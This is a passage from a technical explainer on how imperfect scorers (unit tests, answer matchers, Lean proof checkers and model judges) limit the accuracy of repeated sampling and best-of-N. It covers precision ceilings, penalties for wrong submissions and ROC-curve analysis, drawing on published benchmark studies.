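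A stricter scorer therefore raises the ceiling only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The NVIDIA team's panel of 16 grades accepted 18.7% of correct proofs and 1.1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 17. The scorer in the running example accepts wrong candidates nearly five times as often, but its ratio is 18, so the two scorers would have almost the same ceiling with the same generator.

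False acceptances do more damage than false rejections when correct candidates are rare. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) replayed stored attempts at mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems, with one budget shared across the problems. On the hardest set, giving the next attempt to a problem that looked solvable from a related model's past results solved 27% of the problems, compared with 14% for taking the unsolved problems in turn. The advantage remained when the scorer rejected 20% of correct answers, but it almost disappeared when the scorer accepted 5% of wrong answers. Bae concludes that false acceptances must be rare compared with the generator's success rate. The formula gives the same condition, since precision is high only when f(1 − p) is small compared with tp.

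### What the formula assumes

Like the coverage formula, the success formula treats the candidates for one problem as independent draws with the same rates, so it does not cover rounds of revision. The formula still holds if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. For example, if a set of tests always passes one common wrong program, that program counts toward f on that problem.

The three rates can differ from problem to problem, so the success rate on a benchmark is the formula's average value over its problems. As with coverage, putting average rates into the formula can give a very different figure. Suppose the scorer is the one in the running example, and p is 0.19 for half the problems and 0.01 for the other half. The average p is still 0.1, which gives a ceiling of 0.67, but the ceilings for the two halves are 0.81 and 0.15, which average 0.48.

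Unequal false positive rates have the opposite effect. Suppose every problem has p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, and the scorer accepts half of the wrong candidates on a tenth of the problems and none on the rest. Its average false positive rate is 0.05, as before, but the ceiling is 1 on nine tenths of the problems and 0.17 on the others, for an average of 0.92. A scorer whose false positives are concentrated on a few problems can therefore allow a much higher success rate than one with the same average rate spread evenly.

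Success also levels off sooner than coverage. The acceptance probability s is a weighted average of t and f, so it cannot fall below the smaller of the two. If f is at least 0.05 on every problem and t is larger than f, success on each problem is within 1% of its ceiling after 90 attempts, however hard the problem is. Coverage on a benchmark may keep rising for thousands more attempts, but on problems with a very small p, the scorer will usually have accepted a wrong candidate long before a correct one appears. Iyengar shows that success can keep rising slowly if f is close to zero on some problems.

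### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

Stroebl and colleagues measured the precision ceiling for programming problems on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few human-written tests per problem. They used these original tests as the scorer. For the ground truth, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that other researchers had built with many more tests. A false positive is therefore a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones.

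The generators ranged from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Command Light, a small Cohere model, wrote 1,000 per HumanEval problem because on many problems its programs rarely passed even the original tests. The team dropped problems where any program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. On the remaining 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP problems, the scorer never rejected a correct program, so t was 1.

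For each model and problem, the ceiling a/s is the share of passing programs that are correct. Its average over the problems is the success rate the model would reach by resampling forever. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some ceilings were lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not match that rate with any amount of resampling.

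The comparison depends on a simple inequality. A weaker model cannot catch up by resampling if

P(correct) for the stronger model > P(correct | accepted) for the weaker model

In the running example, the pipeline's ceiling is 67%, so a model that is right 70% of the time on one attempt would beat the pipeline however many samples it draws. The formula also accounts for much of the trend that Stroebl and colleagues found. Even with f fixed, a smaller p lowers the ceiling, although f also changes with the generator.

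The false positives came mainly from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The gap between strong and weak models was wider on these problems. Using the original tests both to choose and to grade programs would have hidden this gap, because every chosen program would have counted as correct.

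Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives. Many had logic errors, some failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and some were too slow on large inputs. In a separate experiment, they asked models to follow rules on variable names, comments and line length. False positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did, so wrong programs that pass the tests also tend to be harder to read and repair.

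The experiment has several limits. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so the comparison with GPT-4o is now mostly of historical interest, although the inequality applies to any pair of models. The exercises are short, and the results may not carry over to larger programs or other subjects. Users often have no human-written tests and would need a model to write them. Such tests may also reject correct programs, which would lower both t and the ceiling.

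The extended tests used as ground truth are imperfect too. If some wrong programs pass them, the true ceilings are lower than measured. But some exercises are ambiguous. One does not specify what to do with an empty list, and the extended tests fail programs that raise an error instead of returning an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mostly because of a fault in the extended tests' code. When a model never passed the original tests on a problem, they had no accepted programs to estimate its ceiling from, so they could only give upper and lower bounds.

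### Varying the scorer's strength

Stroebl and colleagues compared many generators with one scorer per benchmark. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) compared several scorers with one generator, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They chose 28 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, each of which the model solved in 0.2% to 69% of 512 attempts.

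They then compared seven scorers. The weakest accepted everything, and three more rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs. The other three were the benchmark's public tests (about three per problem), its private tests (about 38) and both sets combined. The combined set also served as the ground truth.

To build the three graded scorers, the team ran the generator's wrong programs on a pool of tests and recorded which programs each test caught. For each problem, they chose the group of tests that together caught the share of wrong programs closest to the target, counting each program once. They kept a model-written test only if the generator's correct programs all gave the same output on it, to avoid rejecting correct programs. The 25% scorer used an average of 1.3 tests per problem and the 75% scorer 1.5, so the difference in strength came from which tests were chosen rather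 than how many.

More samples helped mainly when the scorer was strong. The formula shows how strong it has to be. Putting the listed success rate for each problem into a/s, with t = 1, gives these average ceilings for unlimited attempts:

| Share of wrong programs rejected | Average ceiling over the 28 problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% |

Rejecting the first three quarters of the wrong programs raises the ceiling by 20 percentage points, and rejecting the last quarter raises it by 53. By the same calculation, three attempts with a perfect scorer would succeed on 49% of the problems, slightly more than unlimited attempts with a scorer that rejects 75% of wrong programs. Eight attempts with a perfect scorer would succeed on 66%.

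The other way to raise the ceiling is to raise p. Yoshiyama and colleagues trained the model separately for each target problem, using related practice problems it had generated but never the target problem's tests. With the scorer that accepts everything, this training raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. But it made almost no difference on the nine problems where the model initially succeeded less than 10% of the time. With the strongest scorers, the trained model did slightly worse on those nine than the original, because a strong scorer could pick out the original model's rare correct programs.

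These results fit the formula. When the scorer is nearly perfect, a generator with a very small p can succeed by making enough attempts, but with a weak scorer, success depends mostly on p, and more attempts add little. With only 28 problems and one small model, the results do not show exactly where one method overtakes the other.

### When a wrong submission has a cost

A plain success rate treats a wrong submission the same as no submission. In practice a wrong one is often worse, as when a program with a hidden bug goes into use. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, no submission is worth 0 and a wrong submission costs c. Computation is free. The expected value of up to N attempts at one problem is

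value = (1 − (1 − s)^N) × (a − c × f(1 − p)) / s

The first factor grows with N, but the second does not depend on N, so the sign of the second determines whether more attempts help. If a is greater than c × f(1 − p), each extra attempt adds value and the pipeline should continue until the scorer accepts something. If a is smaller, each attempt loses value and the pipeline should not start. If the two are equal, the number of attempts makes no difference. In the running example, the break-even value of c is 2. At p = 0.01 it is 0.18, so even a small penalty for wrong submissions makes the harder problem not worth attempting.

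A limit such as two or five attempts is therefore never the best choice for a single problem with known rates, but it can be for a mixture of problems. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the scorer has t = 1 and f = 0.05, and a wrong submission costs 4. The pipeline cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it must use the same limit for all.

| Limit on attempts | Value per easy problem | Value per hard problem | Average |
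|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.19 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.83 | −0.046 |
| 10 | 0.76 | −1.45 | −0.344 |
| None | 0.76 | −3.16 | −1.199 |

The average peaks at two attempts because the easy problems produce most of their value right away, while the hard ones keep adding wrong submissions. Limiting attempts is a crude way to avoid the hard problems. If the pipeline could detect and skip them, it would set no limit on attempts at the easy ones and would average 0.38, more than three times as much.

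Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval, using 200 programs per problem from each model. They put the programs in random order, submitted the first one that passed the original tests within a given number of attempts, and scored it with the extended tests. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of five penalties for a wrong submission: 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts.

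They attribute the low limits to the spread of difficulty, since most HumanEval problems are either easy or very hard for a given model. They illustrate this with a simplified version that has two kinds of problems and uses rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model had a success rate of 0.87 on the easy problems, which made up 58% of the total, and 0.13 on the hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these rates, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a wrong submission is 0.7, two if it is 1, one if it is 2 and none if it is 10.

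These limits are not general advice. Some models, including those in the Code Llama family, had much higher optimal limits when wrong submissions did little harm, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find the reason. They also did not estimate how much harm a wrong submission does in any real setting. The harm could be severe for security software and slight for a draft that a programmer will check anyway.

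### Why a late acceptance deserves less trust

If p, t and f are known, an acceptance on the fiftieth attempt is as trustworthy as one on the first, because each draw is independent and the probability that an accepted candidate is correct is always a/s. But p is usually unknown, and a run of rejections is evidence that the problem is hard, which makes an accepted candidate more likely to be wrong.

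The mixture above, which starts with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, shows how quickly this happens. The scorer rejects 47.5% of candidates for easy problems and 94% for hard ones, so a problem has a 66% chance of being hard after one rejection and a 97% chance after five. A candidate accepted on the first attempt has an 87% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 81% if the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, 71% on the third, 45% on the fifth and 18% on the tenth.

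This also explains the limit of two attempts. Submitting an accepted candidate is worthwhile only if its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. If the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, the probability is just above this threshold. If it comes on the third, the probability is too low.

*Mining or Synthesis?* reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts a model had needed before the scorer accepted one. They had human experts and two language models check a random sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the percentage each evaluator judged wrong.

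| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 model, 32 billion parameters | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 model, 72 billion parameters | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The experts judged nearly half of the solutions accepted after five to eight attempts to be wrong. The paper attributes these cases largely to lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer. The two models' counts of wrong solutions showed the same upward trend, but one model's count was about half the experts' and the other's about a quarter. Using either model to check the scorer would therefore have greatly understated its errors.

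The paper also proves that trust must fall under certain assumptions. The scorer accepts every correct candidate, f is the same on every problem, and all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. Suppose the first acceptance comes on attempt N. Averaging over the values of p that remain plausible gives a simple result:

P(wrong | first accepted on attempt N) = Nf / (1 + Nf)

With f = 0.05, an accepted candidate has a 5% chance of being wrong on the first attempt, 29% on the eighth, 50% on the twentieth and 83% on the hundredth. The chance reaches 50% when N = 1/f. The experts' figures roughly fit this curve with an f of about 0.16, which would give 24%, 36% and 51% at the middle of the three ranges, but with only three points, many other curves would fit about as well.

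Under these assumptions, the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong approaches 100% as N grows, because p may be arbitrarily close to zero. If p has a minimum above zero, the chance levels off. In the mixture of easy and hard problems, it never exceeds 83%, the share of accepted candidates on the hard problems that are wrong.

The assumption that f is constant matters more, because without it an accepted candidate can be more likely to be correct after a run of rejections. Suppose p is known to be 0.1 and t is 1, but f is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.3. If the scorer accepts the first candidate, that candidate is correct with probability 42%. Ten rejections in a row would be very unlikely if f were 0.3, so they are strong evidence that f is 0.01. If the scorer then accepts the eleventh candidate, that candidate is correct with probability 86%. A run of rejections can mean that the problem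 is hard, which lowers the chance that the next accepted candidate is correct, or that the scorer is strict on that problem, which raises it.

Difficulty has the larger effect in the available measurements. Besides the figures for mathematics, Stroebl and colleagues found that on HumanEval the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. A user who sees only the accepted answer cannot account for this, so a pipeline should also report how many candidates the scorer rejected before accepting one.

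## How often real scorers are wrong

The success formula uses t, the share of correct candidates a scorer accepts, and f, the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Researchers estimate both by comparing the scorer's verdicts with a stricter check, such as a larger set of tests or an expert who reads each solution. The estimates depend on the accuracy of that check and on the models and problems studied. Estimates of f range from almost zero to half.

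### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

HumanEval and MBPP exercises are a few lines long, while SWE-bench is closer to ordinary programming work. Each of its problems includes a bug report, the project's code and the fix the developers made. A model's patch must pass the project's existing tests and the ones the developers added with their fix.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways a wrong patch can pass. The tests may never run the code that the patch affects, or they may run it but check too little, as when a test confirms that a function returns a list without checking the list's contents. To strengthen the tests, the paper's method first traces which code the fix affects and generates tests for it. It then creates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them. The new tests must not depend on incidental details of the developers' fix, or they would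 reject correct patches that work differently.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the scores of the programming tools it studied by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers used a tool called PatchDiff to flag passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong. Eleven of the 22 passed all of the developers' tests, so running the full test suite would have caught only half. Eight of the 22 were wrong because they made extra changes to the program's behavior. To reach the 11.0% estimate, the researchers applied the same error rate to the other flagged patches and added 23 wrong patches from an earlier check.

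The 11.0% is a share of accepted patches, not the false positive rate f, but the two estimates together give a rough value for f. They imply that the tools' patches passed the tests on about 58% of problems and were correct on about 52%. Incorrect patches that passed therefore account for 6.4 points of the remaining 48%, which makes f about 0.13 if the tests never reject a correct patch. If f were the same for every problem, the precision ceiling would be 88% for a bug that the generator fixes half the time and 46% for one that it fixes a tenth of the time.

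Scorers probably don't accept wrong answers at the same rate on every problem. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs on each problem's public tests and then on the full test set. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. If SWE-bench has the same pattern, more attempts are safe on most of its bugs and nearly useless on a few, and a developer who knows only the average rate can't tell which bugs those are.

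### Tests that fail correct programs

Brown and colleagues found flaky tests, which can give different results on the same program, in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems. The tests occasionally failed even the developers' fixes. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fixes sort the items, but some of the model's patches don't, so those patches pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

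Repeated sampling makes flaky tests look more lenient than they are. A patch that passes the tests in one run out of 20 will almost certainly pass at least once if the model submits it 250 times, and coverage counts a single pass as a success. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they left out the problems with flaky tests, so the effect was small in this case.

The tests in CodeContests reject correct programs for other reasons. Some problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one. The benchmark's designers also produced many tests by altering the inputs of existing ones, which sometimes broke the rules of the problem. For example, an altered input might be zero when the problem promises a positive number, and correct programs may then behave differently. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests on the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, at least one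 solution failed on 35 of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions.

To pass, a model that cannot see the tests has to write a correct program that happens to give the output they expect. More attempts make this more likely, so part of the rise in coverage on CodeContests may come from matching the expected outputs rather than from solving more problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave faulty tests as one reason for abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems in the original SWE-bench that made some tasks impossible. Correct patches can fail the tests that OpenAI described as too narrow, which require one way of writing the fix, and those it described as too wide, which check for behavior that isn't in the bug report.

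The other reason was that parts of the benchmark had leaked into models' training data. The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the developers' version of a fix, a model that has memorized that version will pass, while one that works out a different correct fix will fail.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

An answer matcher compares only the final answer with a reference. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the reasoning behind answers that a matcher had accepted. The solutions came from three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialized in mathematics. The problems came from MATH, three years of AIME and the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH.

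The readers marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps, broke the rules of logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They ignored small slips that did not affect the answer. One flawed solution assumed three values of an unknown function and used them to reach the right answer. Another gave the sum of 1, the cube root of 2 and the cube root of 4 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847.

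Wang and colleagues call the share of accepted solutions with flawed reasoning the "false positive rate", although this share is one minus the precision, not the false positive rate as usually defined. The share was higher on harder benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose with more samples under both human grading and the matcher, but the gap between the two persisted. This held for best-of-N, weighted voting and two step-by-step search methods.

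The rate includes some solutions that may not be lucky, because a right answer with no working counts as flawed even if the model could have written a sound argument. The models also date from 2024, before long written reasoning became standard, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

Right answers reached by flawed reasoning inflate coverage more than best-of-N accuracy. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of its attempts. Over 256 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the matcher accepts at least one, and the problem then counts as covered. The problem counts as solved under best-of-256 only if the reward model gives a lucky solution the highest score.

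Wang and colleagues saw this on AIME. Coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy when the matcher did the grading, but the gap was much smaller when people checked the reasoning. A large gap usually suggests that a better scorer could find many more correct solutions. Here, part of the gap came from problems for which the model had produced no sound solution.

Flawed reasoning seems to be much rarer on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 of a small Llama model's solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, all of which reached the reference answer. They chose three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how often the model succeeded.

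| Share of attempts matching the reference answer | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Only six solutions had flawed reasoning, whereas the human experts in *Mining or Synthesis?* rejected between 28% and 49% of the accepted solutions in their sample. The size of this difference means little because the generators, problems and standards were not the same, but its direction agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about difficulty.

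The other three solutions matched an incorrect reference answer. A larger Llama model never matched it in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only one of the 128 GSM8K problems on which that model got no credit. When the reference is wrong, the matcher accepts only that wrong answer, so extra attempts can only do harm.

Formatting mismatches can have a similar effect. If the reference answer is "2 hours", the matcher marks "120 minutes" wrong, and the generator always answers in minutes, then t is zero on that problem. Extra attempts help only if the generator sometimes writes the answer in a form the matcher accepts.

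Whether flawed reasoning matters depends on the purpose. It doesn't matter to an engineer who needs only a number, as long as the number is right, but a mathematician who wants a proof needs the reasoning itself to be correct.

### Proof checkers and misstated theorems

Proof checkers come closest to never accepting a wrong candidate. Lean users typically rely on automated routines to find the steps of a proof, but they don't have to trust those routines, because a small core program called the kernel checks every step of the complete formal proof that the routines produce. Lean could accept a proof of a false statement only if the kernel had a bug or the proof used an unjustified assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. For a correctly stated theorem, the precision ceiling is close to 100%, so the only drawback of a longer search is the extra computation.

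Repeated attempts can then make up for a weaker generator. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts at each Lean proof, solved more problems than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt each.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what its author intended. Experts can carefully check the formal statement of one famous conjecture, but not thousands of statements that a model has translated automatically. Wang and colleagues still described such translation as a significant challenge in 2025.

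When the statement is wrong, every valid proof of it is a false acceptance, so f is 1 and more attempts don't help. Translation mistakes can also make a theorem trivial, as in the example where "for every point" replaced "there is a point". A generator will prove a trivial statement quickly, so misstated theorems may be more common among theorems with accepted proofs than among translations in general.

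### Model judges with an answer key

Researchers can measure a judge's errors directly on problems with known answers. Iyengar did this with eight language models' verdicts on Llama 3.1 70B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

The ratio of t to f is 1.8, so a judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8. If those rates held on every problem, the ceiling would be 81% for a generator that is right 70% of the time and 17% for one that is right 10% of the time. These judges are now old. The panel in the NVIDIA system accepted only about 1% of wrong proofs, but it required 16 perfect grades and rejected most correct proofs.

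Judges can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. In another of Iyengar's datasets, a language model estimated the probability that a patch for a SWE-bench Verified problem was correct. With one patch per problem, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the problems, while submitting only those rated 0.5 or higher solved 25.1%. The judge had therefore rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and with no further attempts, those problems stayed unsolved.

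### Model judges without one

Many tasks have no answer key. For a research proposal, the closest thing to ground truth is expert opinion, and experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models share experts' preferences among proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after the discussion.

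This selection was necessary because agreement was otherwise poor. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, agreement among strongly confident judgments was 68%. On the final 92 pairs, the team estimated agreement at 77%, using scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 of these pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

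The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences on 41% to 60% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, but its 60% is weak evidence of skill because guessing gives anything from about 40% to 60% on a test this small. If all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% in a third to a half of such experiments. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Guessing would be unlikely to produce both gains.

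Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Errors in the researchers' own preferences explain little of the gap between models and people. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the researchers who set the labels and those who checked them were right equally often and made their errors independently. Each would have to be right about 87% of the time for them to agree on 77% of pairs. A model that agreed with these labels on 60% of pairs would then be right on about 64%.

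Some of the models' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on it 42% of the time, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

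Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, matching the researchers on 69% of them. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched them on only about four of the other 18 pairs. A judge this far below chance has a preference that the researchers don't share, and more sampling would give that preference more chances to affect the result.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, and the models could not search the web. The objection is fair for the human benchmark, since experts might agree more after an hour's work. It is less convincing for the models' scores, because only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

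*LigBench* (2026) found higher agreement than *TASTE* when it compared a model's choices with those of PhD-level AI researchers on 100 randomly chosen pairs of research ideas. The model and the researchers agreed on which idea was better overall in 71% of pairs, on soundness in 73% and on the size of the contribution in 79%. The two papers used different ideas, experts and questions, so their results do not contradict each other, and neither 60% nor 79% is a general accuracy rate for model judges on research.

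### The same scorer with a different generator

The same scorer can have different error rates with different generators. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 generators, those with higher success rates also tended to have a larger share of their wrong programs pass, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). On MBPP, the correlation across ten generators was 0.95.

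This is probably because weak models make obvious mistakes. A program that crashes or solves the wrong problem will fail almost any test. A stronger model avoids those mistakes, so more of its remaining errors involve unusual inputs, which a small set of tests is more likely to omit.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong for weaker models, because that share also depends on how often the generator is right. The table uses Iyengar's two rates to extend the earlier example of a weak and a strong generator to more success rates. As before, the tests accept every correct program.

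| Generator | Success rate (p) | Wrong programs that pass (f) | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Strong | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Strong | 70% | 31% | 12% |
| Strong | 90% | 31% | 3% |

The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable than the weak model's only if its success rate is above about 70%. GPT-4o's success rate is well above that on HumanEval's short exercises. On harder problems, a strong model might succeed only half the time. If its wrong programs passed as often as they do here, its accepted programs would be less reliable than the weak model's. Stroebl and colleagues' result may therefore not hold on benchmarks that are difficult for strong models.

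With graded scorers, changing the threshold can remove the tendency to accept a larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only nine of the 19 then accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance.

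The reward models gave higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, both right and wrong. Raising the threshold corrects for this, but that isn't possible when a program must already pass every test in a set. The evidence is limited to two models from one family on one benchmark. The 19 reward models also scored the same answers, so their results are not independent.

A generator's size or overall ability does not always predict how reliable its accepted answers are. On AIME, Wang and colleagues found flawed reasoning in a smaller share of accepted solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model than from a 70-billion-parameter general-purpose Llama model. The Llama model more often skipped steps and made logical errors.

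A developer who changes the generator should therefore measure the scorer again, as Iyengar recommends. This can take a lot of labelled data if the scorer has to be very accurate. With t at 0.9 and a generator that is right 1% of the time, a 90% ceiling requires an f of at most about 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need to see the scorer reject about 3,000 wrong candidates in a row. A trial with 100 wrong candidates would be too small, because a scorer with an f of 1%, ten times too high, would still reject all of them 37% of the time.

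## Graded scores: what the ROC curve says about best-of-N and rejection sampling

An accept-or-reject scorer has one true positive rate and one false positive rate on a given problem. A graded scorer, such as a reward model, has a different pair of rates for every threshold. A strict threshold accepts few wrong candidates but rejects many correct ones, and a lenient one does the reverse. The ROC curve shows these pairs. The curve and the generator's success rate p together determine how accurate best-of-N and rejection sampling are on that problem.

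### From scores to a curve

Suppose a scorer grades eight candidates for one problem, four correct and four wrong. The last two columns give the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F if the pipeline accepts that row's candidate and every other candidate that scores at least as high.

| Score | Candidate | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |
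| 0.80 | Correct | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | Correct | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

Plotting T against F gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is too high for anything to pass, and ends at the top right, where everything passes. A scorer that grades at random accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal.

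The area under the curve, a common summary of a scorer's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table, the correct candidate has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the area is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1.

An accept-or-reject scorer is a graded scorer with only two grades. In the running example, its ROC curve consists of two straight lines that connect the point at F = 0.05 and T = 0.9 to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A pipeline can reach any point on either line by choosing between two neighboring thresholds with a weighted coin toss. If ties count as half, the area under the curve is 0.925.

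### Accuracy and cost from the curve

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyze both methods for a single problem on which every answer is either right or wrong. With no limit on the number of draws, the accuracy of rejection sampling is the precision ceiling at its threshold, and its average cost is one divided by the probability that the scorer accepts a candidate:

accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

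average number of draws = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

A threshold that accepts one candidate in 20 therefore costs 20 draws on average. In the running example, the average is 7.4 draws.

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, because the winning score varies from batch to batch. Its accuracy is therefore an integral over the whole curve:

r(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ r(F)^(N − 1) dF

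The formula subtracts the probability that a wrong candidate wins from 1. Suppose a share F of all wrong candidates score higher than a particular wrong candidate. A new candidate scores lower than that one with probability r(F), so the first candidate beats all N − 1 others with probability r(F)^(N − 1). The integral averages this probability over all wrong candidates, and N(1 − p) is the average number of wrong candidates in a batch. With a perfect scorer, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

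*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that also covers answers of varying quality. It averages the true quality at each rank in the score distribution, weighted by how likely the winner is to have that rank. As N grows, the weight moves toward the top ranks. Half the time, the winner comes from the top 6.7% of the distribution with 10 candidates, the top 0.7% with 100, and the top 0.07% with 1,000.

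These formulas assume that a candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that breaks this assumption by using the whole batch to grade each candidate. It can, for instance, use the number of other candidates that reached the same answer. The scorer improved best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 6% over strong existing methods.

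### The slope at the origin sets the limit

As the threshold rises, T and F both shrink, and what matters is how many correct candidates still pass for each wrong one. Near the origin, that ratio approaches the slope of the curve there, T′(0). If T(0) = 0, meaning that no threshold accepts correct candidates without also accepting some wrong ones, and the curve is smooth near the origin, Dorner and colleagues prove that both methods approach the same accuracy:

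limit = T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

This is the precision ceiling formula with the slope in place of t/f. With p = 0.1, a slope of 18 gives 0.67, the ceiling in the running example, and a slope of 100 gives 0.92. The rest of the curve affects how quickly accuracy approaches the limit but not the limit itself.

If some correct candidates score higher than every possible wrong one, T(0) is above zero and both methods can reach 100% accuracy. Rejection sampling then needs a finite number of draws on average, 1/(pT(0)). If p = 0.1 and a tenth of the correct candidates score that high, the average is 100 draws.

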